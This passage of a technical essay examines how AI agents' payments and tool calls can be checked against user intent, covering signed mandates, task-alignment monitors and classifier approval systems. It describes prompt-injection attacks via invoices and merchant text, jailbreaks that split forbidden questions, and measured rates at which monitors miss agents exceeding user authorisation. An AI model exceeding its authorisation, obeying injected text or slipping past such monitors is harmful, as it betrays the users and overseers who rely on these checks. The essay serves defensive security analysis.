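Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness when they attacked AP2's published code. The sample approval card identifies the payee by a name the merchant chooses, while the mandate uses an identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user. The signed limits blocked all of their attempts to change an amount or extend a permission to another payee.

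Both designs are still at an early stage. Verifiable Intent was at draft 0.1 in April 2026, when version 0.2 of AP2 came out. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, standardisation will continue in two FIDO working groups, one on authentication for agents and one on payments. A company that adopts either design now should expect its format to change.

### What a £200 limit stops

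Suppose that one evening the user signs a mandate letting the assistant pay plumbing invoices of up to £200 overnight. How well this protects the user depends on what else the mandate fixes. "Payee fixed" in the table means the mandate contains the identifier of Hill Plumbing's real account.

| Payment the agent attempts | £200 limit only | £200 limit, payee fixed | £200 limit, payee fixed, one payment only |
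|---|---|---|---|
| £1,800 to Hill Plumbing | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| £180 to another firm | Paid | Refused | Refused |
| A second £180 to Hill Plumbing | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| £195 to Hill Plumbing when the invoice is for £180 | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| A genuine invoice for £210 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The limit blocks a payment of £1,800 but not a payment within the limit to the wrong payee. Specifying the payee in the mandate protects more against theft, since an attacker usually gains nothing when a real plumber is overpaid. This works only if the payee's identifier is correct. A user who copies an account number from a fraudulent invoice into the mandate will authorise payments to the fraudster.

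The £195 payment passes under all three mandates because the user did not set an exact amount. Only requiring approval of the exact invoice would stop it. The limit's drawback is that it blocks the £210 invoice, and the assistant would have to wait until morning to ask the user about it.

Without a limit on the total, an attacker can take up to the per-payment limit multiplied by the number of payments, so ten payments of £200 come to £2,000. Under AP2's rules, agents must not approve a second purchase under the same open mandate unless the verifier has rejected the first, but this relies on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. Credential providers and networks may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the published code, two payments that were each within a budget both went through unless the developer's own software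 stored the running total.

### When the user signs the wrong limits

A chain of valid signatures can lead back to limits the user never wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rates eight of them high in at least one type of deployment. Several of these need no forged signature, because the attacker influences what the agent writes before the user signs.

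In the main example, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. One component of the agent should object if a proposed mandate exceeds the user's request, but after an update it accepts excuses too easily. A dishonest merchant then claims that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and supplies a quote that names no payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee. The approval screen shows both terms but presents them as normal allowances for changes at checkout. The user approves, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

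Every signature in this example is valid and the screen hides nothing, so it is debatable whether the payment violated the user's expressed intent. The user said "no more than $50" but explicitly accepted $80. The bank cannot notice the contradiction because it sees only the mandate. In AP2's defense, the limit arguably worked, since the camera cost $30 too much instead of $3,000 too much. The missing payee is more serious, because it would have let the money go to anyone.

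Aviv and colleagues recommend that a merchant's text should never justify raising a maximum or removing a restriction. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and make clear when the mandate names no payee. It should also reject a maximum above the user's original limit, which requires getting that limit from a source other than the agent, such as a box where the user typed "$50". Malware on a compromised device could change that figure too.

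Another of their examples concerns a field sent alongside the payment mandate. In AP2's sample code, the agent can use this field to report that the customer has passed an extra identity check, and nobody verifies the report. A fraudster with a stolen card could claim a check that never happened. Unsigned fields in a signed request are a familiar problem, and signing this one would solve it only if some component other than the agent made the statement.

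No complete public deployment of AP2 existed when Aviv and colleagues did their work, so they built their own and attacked that. Their examples show that the failures are possible, but not how often they would occur in a bank's system. They also wrote a scanner for such weaknesses, which detected all six threats they tested in one type of deployment. In a system with several cooperating agents, it detected only three of five and missed the poisoned merchant text that the camera example depends on.

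AP2 presents mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user saw, for use in disputes. The Tamarin results for ASU suggest interpreting that evidence more cautiously, because without an honest screen they prove only which key signed which text. A customer who disputes the $80 charge could be telling the truth about what they understood even if the mandate is valid.

### What an AI server could borrow from these designs

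A bank can enforce a mandate because it makes the payment itself. An AI server often only proposes an action, which the client then carries out. The server can enforce a mandate as a bank does when it runs the tool on its own machines, for example if the provider's server sends the payment instruction for Hill Plumbing. Like ASU's gateway, it could then store the call, show the user a card written from it and run only the stored version.

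To get a user's signed approval of an action, the provider needs a way to reach the user that doesn't pass through the client, and a key that the user registered in advance. A person with a paid account and a phone could have both, but a customer who reaches the model through a reseller's pooled account probably has neither. When a company's script runs overnight, nobody is there to approve the action.

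When the client runs the tool, the server can't enforce approval. It could sign the proposed call, as Liu and colleagues suggest for protecting replies from routers, and the client could forward that signature to show the bank what the model proposed. The bank would still need the customer's approval, because a compromised client can get the model to propose a £780 payment by sending it a false prompt.

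AP2's designers write that their model of signed limits could extend beyond payments, and they allow others to define new kinds of mandate and limit. For example, a user might sign a statement that, until 6 p.m., their coding agent may read files in one project folder and may not send email. The server could require this mandate with each request and refuse to propose any action outside its limits.

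*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests similar limits. At the start of a session, trusted software signs a list of the resources and types of action the task requires. Later agents in the chain can receive only the same permissions or narrower ones. The system also records earlier actions, so it can forbid combinations. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential documents or send outside email, but not to do both in one session.

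To test the limits separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, attacks that sent data out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the limits, depending on the type of task, and never with them. Checking each action against the declared task reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%. The share of genuine tasks the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

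Muruaga leaves other software to check the arguments of each call. A session that allows payments would therefore allow a payment of £780 as well as one of £180, unless the bank or another program checked the amount. The declared task is also unreliable if malware starts the session, because the malware can declare any task.

Limits on tools that run on the client have a further weakness. The client writes the list of tools, so a compromised client could offer the model a tool called "read_project_notes" that actually searches the whole disk. The call would appear to fit the mandate, because the server has only the client's description of the tool. A bank doesn't have this problem with a payment, since it knows what its own payment system will do.

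A mandate also needs something definite to limit. Many requests to an AI server ask only for text, such as "Write a firm reply to Hill Plumbing about the late repair". The reply has no amount or payee for code to check against a signed limit. To decide whether the reply fits the request, the server has to interpret the meaning of both.

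## Checking what a prompt means

Signatures, attestation and mandates deal with things that software can compare exactly, such as bytes, keys and amounts. A semantic check instead uses a judge, usually a language model, to decide what a prompt or action means and whether it fits a stated task or policy.

Every semantic check compares one thing with another, and it can't detect an error in the thing it uses as its standard. Engineers have built or proposed four main kinds:

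| Check | What it examines | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The prompt, sometimes with the model's reply | Written rules about acceptable use |
| Behavioural | The prompt and the actions that follow | The same user's past activity |
| Task alignment | The action an agent plans to take | The task stated in the prompt |
| Restatement | The system's interpretation of the request | What the user says they want |

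### Prompts against a usage policy

The simplest policy check takes a written policy and the text to judge under it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable models that work this way. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a verdict. A developer can write a policy against fake product reviews, for example, and revise it without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning requires a lot of computation. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

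"Pay the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing" and "Pay the £780 invoice from Hill Plumbing" both comply with any sensible policy for a payment assistant. Neither the prompt nor the policy shows which amount the user intended, so even a more capable model would classify both as compliant.

Policy checks can work well at a large scale when the policy is narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks each reply together with its prompt, because attackers had got past an earlier version by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and scattering them through a long text. A detector that uses little compute examines the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. On Anthropic's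 production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. In over 1,700 hours, testers found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

The rate is low partly because few legitimate prompts resemble a request for help with a nerve agent. A policy check can stop a forged prompt only if the attacker asks for something the policy forbids for everyone.

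### Prompts against past behaviour

A behavioural check could stop the £780 payment if Hill Plumbing's last eight invoices were all under £200. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, in which the system learns a baseline from earlier activity, then flags unusual sequences of tool calls, unusual arguments or access to unfamiliar resources. The paper compares this to the software that companies use to detect odd behaviour on employees' accounts. It presents the method as a complement to logging and gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

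The check would also flag a genuine £780 bill after a burst pipe. Like any detector, it can't distinguish forged requests from honest ones that look the same.

An agent's behaviour is a less stable baseline than a person's spending. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs. Given the same sentence from the user, it may open the invoice before checking the payee one week and do the reverse the next. A provider that receives requests through a reseller's pooled account has a worse problem, because the account's history mixes many people's behaviour.

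Behavioural checks also need records that users may not want anyone to keep. A full log can contain the user's tasks, the agent's reasoning and personal data from the documents it read. Surapani and colleagues note that this makes the log a valuable target for attackers. They suggest encrypting selected fields, limiting what staff can use the log for, deleting old entries and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so they reveal little about any one person. Each measure can remove information the check needs. If the provider deletes entries after 30 days, for example, it will have no record of the previous bill from a plumber who bills every quarter.

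### A hundred forgeries in ten million prompts

Forgeries may be much rarer across all of a server's traffic than the one in 10,000 assumed earlier for a payment assistant. If 100 of 10 million prompts were forged, a detector that catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of honest prompts would catch 95 forgeries and raise 99,999 false alarms. About one alarm in 1,054 would be correct.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last five forgeries. The table keeps the other assumptions the same:

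| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Forgeries caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 95 | About 1 in 1,054 |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 95 | About 1 in 54 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 95 | About half |

The 0.05% is the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged. Nobody has shown that a detector could catch 95% of forged prompts while flagging that small a share of traffic, and this is unlikely because the payments look ordinary.

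An alarm from the 1% detector is still informative. It raises the chance that a given prompt was forged from one in 100,000 to about 95 times that.

### Planned actions against the stated task

Most recent work on semantic checks concerns task alignment, mainly as a defence against prompt injection. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024), an early example, describes a system that checks whether an instruction serves the user's request, rather than whether it is harmful.

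A model first extracts the tasks from the user's messages. It then extracts every instruction from the agent's plans, its tool calls and the results that tools return, and rates from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each task. An instruction e fails the check if

Σₜ s(e, t) = 0

where s(e, t) is the rating of e for task t and the sum covers all the user's tasks. Task Shield blocks tool calls that fail and reminds the agent what the user asked for.

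Jia and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Under the most effective of three attacks, the attacker's success rate fell from 47.69% to 2.07%, and the share of users' tasks the agent completed rose from 50.08% to 69.79%. The defense was weakest in banking, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded.

If the PDF from Hill Plumbing contains a hidden instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger, that action contributes nothing to paying an invoice and should fail the check. A changed account number is harder to catch because the payment still seems to contribute to paying Hill Plumbing, and any rating above zero passes. Jia and colleagues also allow for requests such as "Complete my to-do list tasks", where the list supplies the tasks. Anyone who can edit that list can add a task that passes the check.

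*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source safeguards that Meta uses in production. One of them, AlignmentCheck, uses a model to check an agent's step-by-step reasoning for signs of injection or departure from the user's goal. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, it detected 83% of attacks in a proprietary dataset, with a 2.5% false alarm rate. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall's safeguards together reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%. Chennabasappa and colleagues still called AlignmentCheck experimental.

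Defences often do worse once attackers can observe them and try again. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks revised after each failure. On a small Qwen model, the best attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7% of the time with fixed attacks and 41.8% with revised ones. Some of the increase may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the revised attacks on 40 selected as vulnerable.

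He and colleagues attribute the failures partly to defences that look for suspicious text, because an attacker can reword an injected instruction endlessly. Their method, RETA, trains the agent to reason after each tool result about whether its next action follows from the user's task, which stays the same. During training, a simulated attacker earns extra reward for finding new kinds of attack, so that the agent learns to resist more than a few. With RETA, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another, and no single kind reached 10%.

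Other designs keep the attacker's text away from the component that makes the decision. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives only the user's instruction and the list of tools, and lists the expected actions. The system allows an action that exactly matches an expected one and blocks a call to an unexpected tool. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the difference matters. For the invoice, the planner can predict a payment of £180 to Hill Plumbing but not the account number, which appears only in the PDF. The language model would therefore have to judge the account number, the argument a thief would most want to change.

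Google takes a similar approach in Chrome, where an agent can browse and shop for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or vetoes each proposed action. It receives a summary of the action but no raw text from web pages, so a page's text can't influence it directly. Chrome is also designed to pause before a payment and have the user approve or complete it. Parker gives no success rates for the critic.

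### Claude Code's automatic approvals

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for a task-alignment check in everyday use. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier decides whether to allow most actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic began making this mode the default for several subscription types in August 2026.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the tool results, which might contain an injection. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

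On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's consent. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history.

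*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, produced much worse figures using deliberately ambiguous requests, such as ones that left unclear how many files or machines the agent could touch. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. Many of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine.

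The two tests measured different things, since staff don't write ambiguous requests on purpose. They also used different methods to determine which actions were authorised. Anthropic used actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged later, while the independent researchers had a Claude model label the actions and added human checks. A large part of the gap between 17% and 81% may therefore come from the choice of requests and labels.

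Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. That result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without it.

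### Why a forged prompt passes

All these systems take the user's task from the prompt. He and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker cannot modify it. If malware changes £180 to £780 before the prompt reaches the server, the stated task is to pay £780, and a payment of that amount matches it. An agent that noticed £180 on the invoice and tried to pay that amount might fail the check.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. It defines a function

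H(a, h, o)

which equals 1 if action a, after a history h, serves the user's objective o, and 0 if it doesn't. The function judges each action separately, so it can object when a cooking assistant records sound in the user's kitchen, even if the recording might help it suggest recipes. But o is an input. When an attacker replaces o, the function correctly returns 1 for the attacker's payment. Task alignment can therefore catch a hidden instruction in the PDF, but not a forged sentence from the user.

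Anthropic found a closely similar problem in Claude Code. The main agent can give part of a job to a second agent, whose classifier treats the main agent's instruction as the user's message. As a result, Anthropic writes, "tasks look fully authorized". Claude Code therefore checks the instruction when the main agent delegates the work, while the system can still identify it as written by an agent.

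If a prompt is changed before it reaches an AI server, the server can't look back at the original, but it can require evidence of who sent the message. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks each human message for a code made with a shared key, and checks the agent's actions against a policy. The codes blocked impersonation attempts that the action policy alone missed. As with other authenticated prompts, malware that can use the real user's key would still get a valid code.

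### Restating the request

In restatement, the system writes out its interpretation of the request, and the user, who knows what they wanted, confirms or corrects it. AP2 requires this step when the user will be absent for a purchase.

When the assistant restates a request, the user can catch a misunderstanding as well as a forgery. If Hill Plumbing has sent two invoices for £180, the assistant can check which one the user means by asking, "Pay £180 for the boiler repair on 3 November?" If malware has changed the amount to £780, the question will show that figure, and the user can refuse.

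Claude Code uses restatement when it presents a plan before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. This suggests that people think harder about plans, although plans may also be poor more often than individual actions are.

Anthropic also commissioned a study of how well people notice dangerous commands. While 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the software replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

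The participants worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a computer command is harder to judge than a sentence about a plumber. Anthropic also published the study to support a change it wanted to make. But the decline over a session fits the older worry that people learn to click OK, so a server would do better to restate a few important requests than all of them.

Against a compromised client, the restatement needs a trusted display or a second device, like any other request for approval.

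### The wish, the request and the server's record

"Intent" can mean several things in these checks. The user might wish to settle the plumbing bill before a late fee is due. The expressed request is "Pay the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing", which may leave out or misstate part of that wish. To enforce intent, the server needs something more definite than the wish or the request.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, deliberately leave the user's mental state out of their definition. They distinguish four things:

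- expressed intent, the request as the user stated it
- inferred intent, the software's interpretation of that request
- authorised intent, the part of the interpretation that existing permissions allow
- the intent certificate, a short-lived record on the server that sets out the permitted actions and their limits.

For the invoice, the certificate could permit one payment to Hill Plumbing of up to £180. The server would hide unrelated tools from the model and check each proposed tool call against the certificate before running it. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50, and the server refuses to create one for 2350.

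They state the main rule as

P(u) ⪯ P(a)

where P(a) is everything the agent's software may ever do, P(u) is what it may do for request u, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A mistaken certificate can never give the agent a permission it lacked. Keeping the agent within the user's request is harder, because that depends on whether the certificate describes the request correctly.

In 306 trials with language models, no unsafe action ran to completion, but the system accepted unsafe proposals at rates of 9% to 27%, all as drafts awaiting approval. An extra step removed these drafts but made the system considerably less useful. Zhu and Wang conclude that the precision of the certificates is the main remaining problem.

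The certificate comes only from the authenticated user message. Attachments, web pages, earlier replies and long-term memory can't add permissions, so a false account number planted in the assistant's memory doesn't become part of what the user authorised. But this protection depends on the message itself being genuine. If malware submits "Pay the £780 invoice" from the user's account, the server will write a certificate for £780 that matches the message, even though the user didn't send it.

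### The case that "verified intent" is a category error

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no check of this kind should be described as verifying intent. Their argument has five premises:

1. Before an agent acts, a system can ask whether the action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. These are different questions.
2. Software can settle whether an action follows the rules. It can predict that a payment will stay under £200 and later confirm that it did.
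3. What the user wanted has no formal definition, so a system has no definitive standard against which to check it.
4. Nobody can confirm it afterwards either, because the user's state of mind is unobservable. Feedback is only indirect evidence, and people judge an action partly by how it turned out.
5. To call something verified implies that someone has confirmed it.

They conclude that "verified intent" is a category error, because "verified" describes confirmed facts and a system can only estimate intent. They therefore think the name of Mastercard's Verifiable Intent could mislead users and regulators, although they consider its cryptography sound.

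The third premise is open to dispute, because Zhu and Wang give a usable definition and software can check an action against their certificate. But their definition covers the user's request, not the user's wish, so Bhatia and Neuman could accept it and keep their conclusion. The fourth premise matters more, since a better definition wouldn't make the wish observable.

A mathematical argument is sometimes made alongside this one. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a procedure could always determine whether a program will ever pay Hill Plumbing, it could also be used to determine whether a program that makes no payments ever finishes. We would add an instruction to pay Hill Plumbing when the program finishes, then use the procedure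 to check whether the modified program ever makes the payment. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine whether a program finishes for all programs.

Bhatia and Neuman cite a survey by Shi and colleagues that uses Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour across all inputs. They say their own claim doesn't rest on this argument. The theorem concerns exactly defined properties, and they hold that intent has no exact definition. The theorem also wouldn't prevent a server from checking one proposed payment, because the server can compare £780 with £180 without predicting everything the agent might do.

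### Setting a threshold without knowing the answer

A system that estimates intent still has to decide when to act. Suppose it acts whenever it is at least 90% confident. To check whether that confidence is accurate, its engineers would need to collect many actions scored at 90% and count how many matched what the user wanted. They can't make that count because they don't know what the user wanted, a problem Bhatia and Neuman call the calibration paradox.

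Complaints are a poor measure of whether a prompt reflected the user's intent. If the assistant pays Hill Plumbing £195 for a £180 invoice and the user doesn't notice, the payment is recorded as a success. A user might also complain about a payment they did request if the repair turns out to be bad. Engineers who adjust the threshold until complaints fall may only be measuring how much error people tolerate.

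If the threshold is very high, the system will ask more questions and people will read them less carefully. Bhatia and Neuman propose basing the threshold mainly on whether the action can be undone. Saving a draft reply to Hill Plumbing would need little confidence, and an irreversible bank transfer would need a lot.

The score also loses its value when it passes between companies. A client could send the AI server a score of 92% confidence that a prompt reflects the user's intent, but the server wouldn't know how the client produced that number. The server could accept the score unchecked, try to repeat the judgement without the original evidence, or ask for the user's private conversation. A compromised client could send 100% for any prompt, and Bhatia and Neuman argue that trusting a bare score is worse than receiving none.

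### Proof about a key and proof about a person

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar limit in cryptography. They distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation, or evidence that stops someone from credibly denying an act. Existing systems reliably achieve key-holder non-repudiation, which proves that whoever held a private key produced a signature. Intent non-repudiation would also prove that a person understood and intended a particular effect.

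The difference grows as an agent does more of the work. A user might sign "Sort out this month's bills", and a model then chooses which invoices to pay, in what order and which accounts to use. The signature is genuine, but the model's reasoning in getting from that sentence to a £780 transfer leaves no cryptographic proof that the user wanted the transfer. Surapani and colleagues write that this gap "cannot be solved by more cryptography".

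They see two ways to narrow it. A person can approve each important action, or engineers can use formal methods to prove that the action falls within the original instruction. Such a proof is feasible for an instruction like "Pay no more than £200 to this account". It is much harder for "Sort out this month's bills", because somebody must first decide exactly what the instruction permits.

Otsuka and colleagues likewise list verifying semantic intent among five gaps in identity systems for AI agents that no current technology or regulation resolves. They argue that engineering alone won't close these gaps.

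### What an estimate is good for

Even if a server cannot verify a user's intent, it can check that a payment matches an authenticated request. If the request was for £180 and a model's mistake or a hidden instruction raised the amount, the check would stop the payment. The server can accurately describe a successful check only as a match with the request, because the check doesn't establish what the user wanted.

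Experiments can also provide some of the missing answers. In AgentDojo, researchers assign the user's task, so they know what counts as success and can measure how often a check is wrong. The results are hard to apply to real people, who may be vague, change their minds or want things they haven't mentioned. The gap between the two tests of auto mode shows how hard this can be.

Bhatia and Neuman themselves recommend estimating intent. They want a system to report a plain pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain score for how well the action fits the user's intent. Such a score can help decide when to interrupt someone. A simple rule is to ask if

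p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the request is forged, r the chance that the user would notice, L the loss if it went ahead and c the cost of the interruption.

Suppose the possible loss in the earlier example of 10 million prompts is £780. After an alarm, p is about one in 1,054, so asking the user is worth about 74 pence if the user always notices a forgery, or about 10 pence if users notice only as often as Anthropic's testers did. Without an alarm, p falls to about one in two million, and asking is worth less than a tenth of a penny even if the user always notices. A detector can still be useful for choosing whom to ask even if more than 99.9% of its alarms are false.

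Asking the user is often better than refusing, because a refusal can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a non-refundable deposit on a flat and then passes the application to a letting agency's agent. That agent demands the user's full bank history, so a security monitor stops the process and the user loses the deposit. They argue that the system should first show the user what has happened and let them choose between losing the deposit and sharing the data. They leave open what the system should do if the user is asleep.
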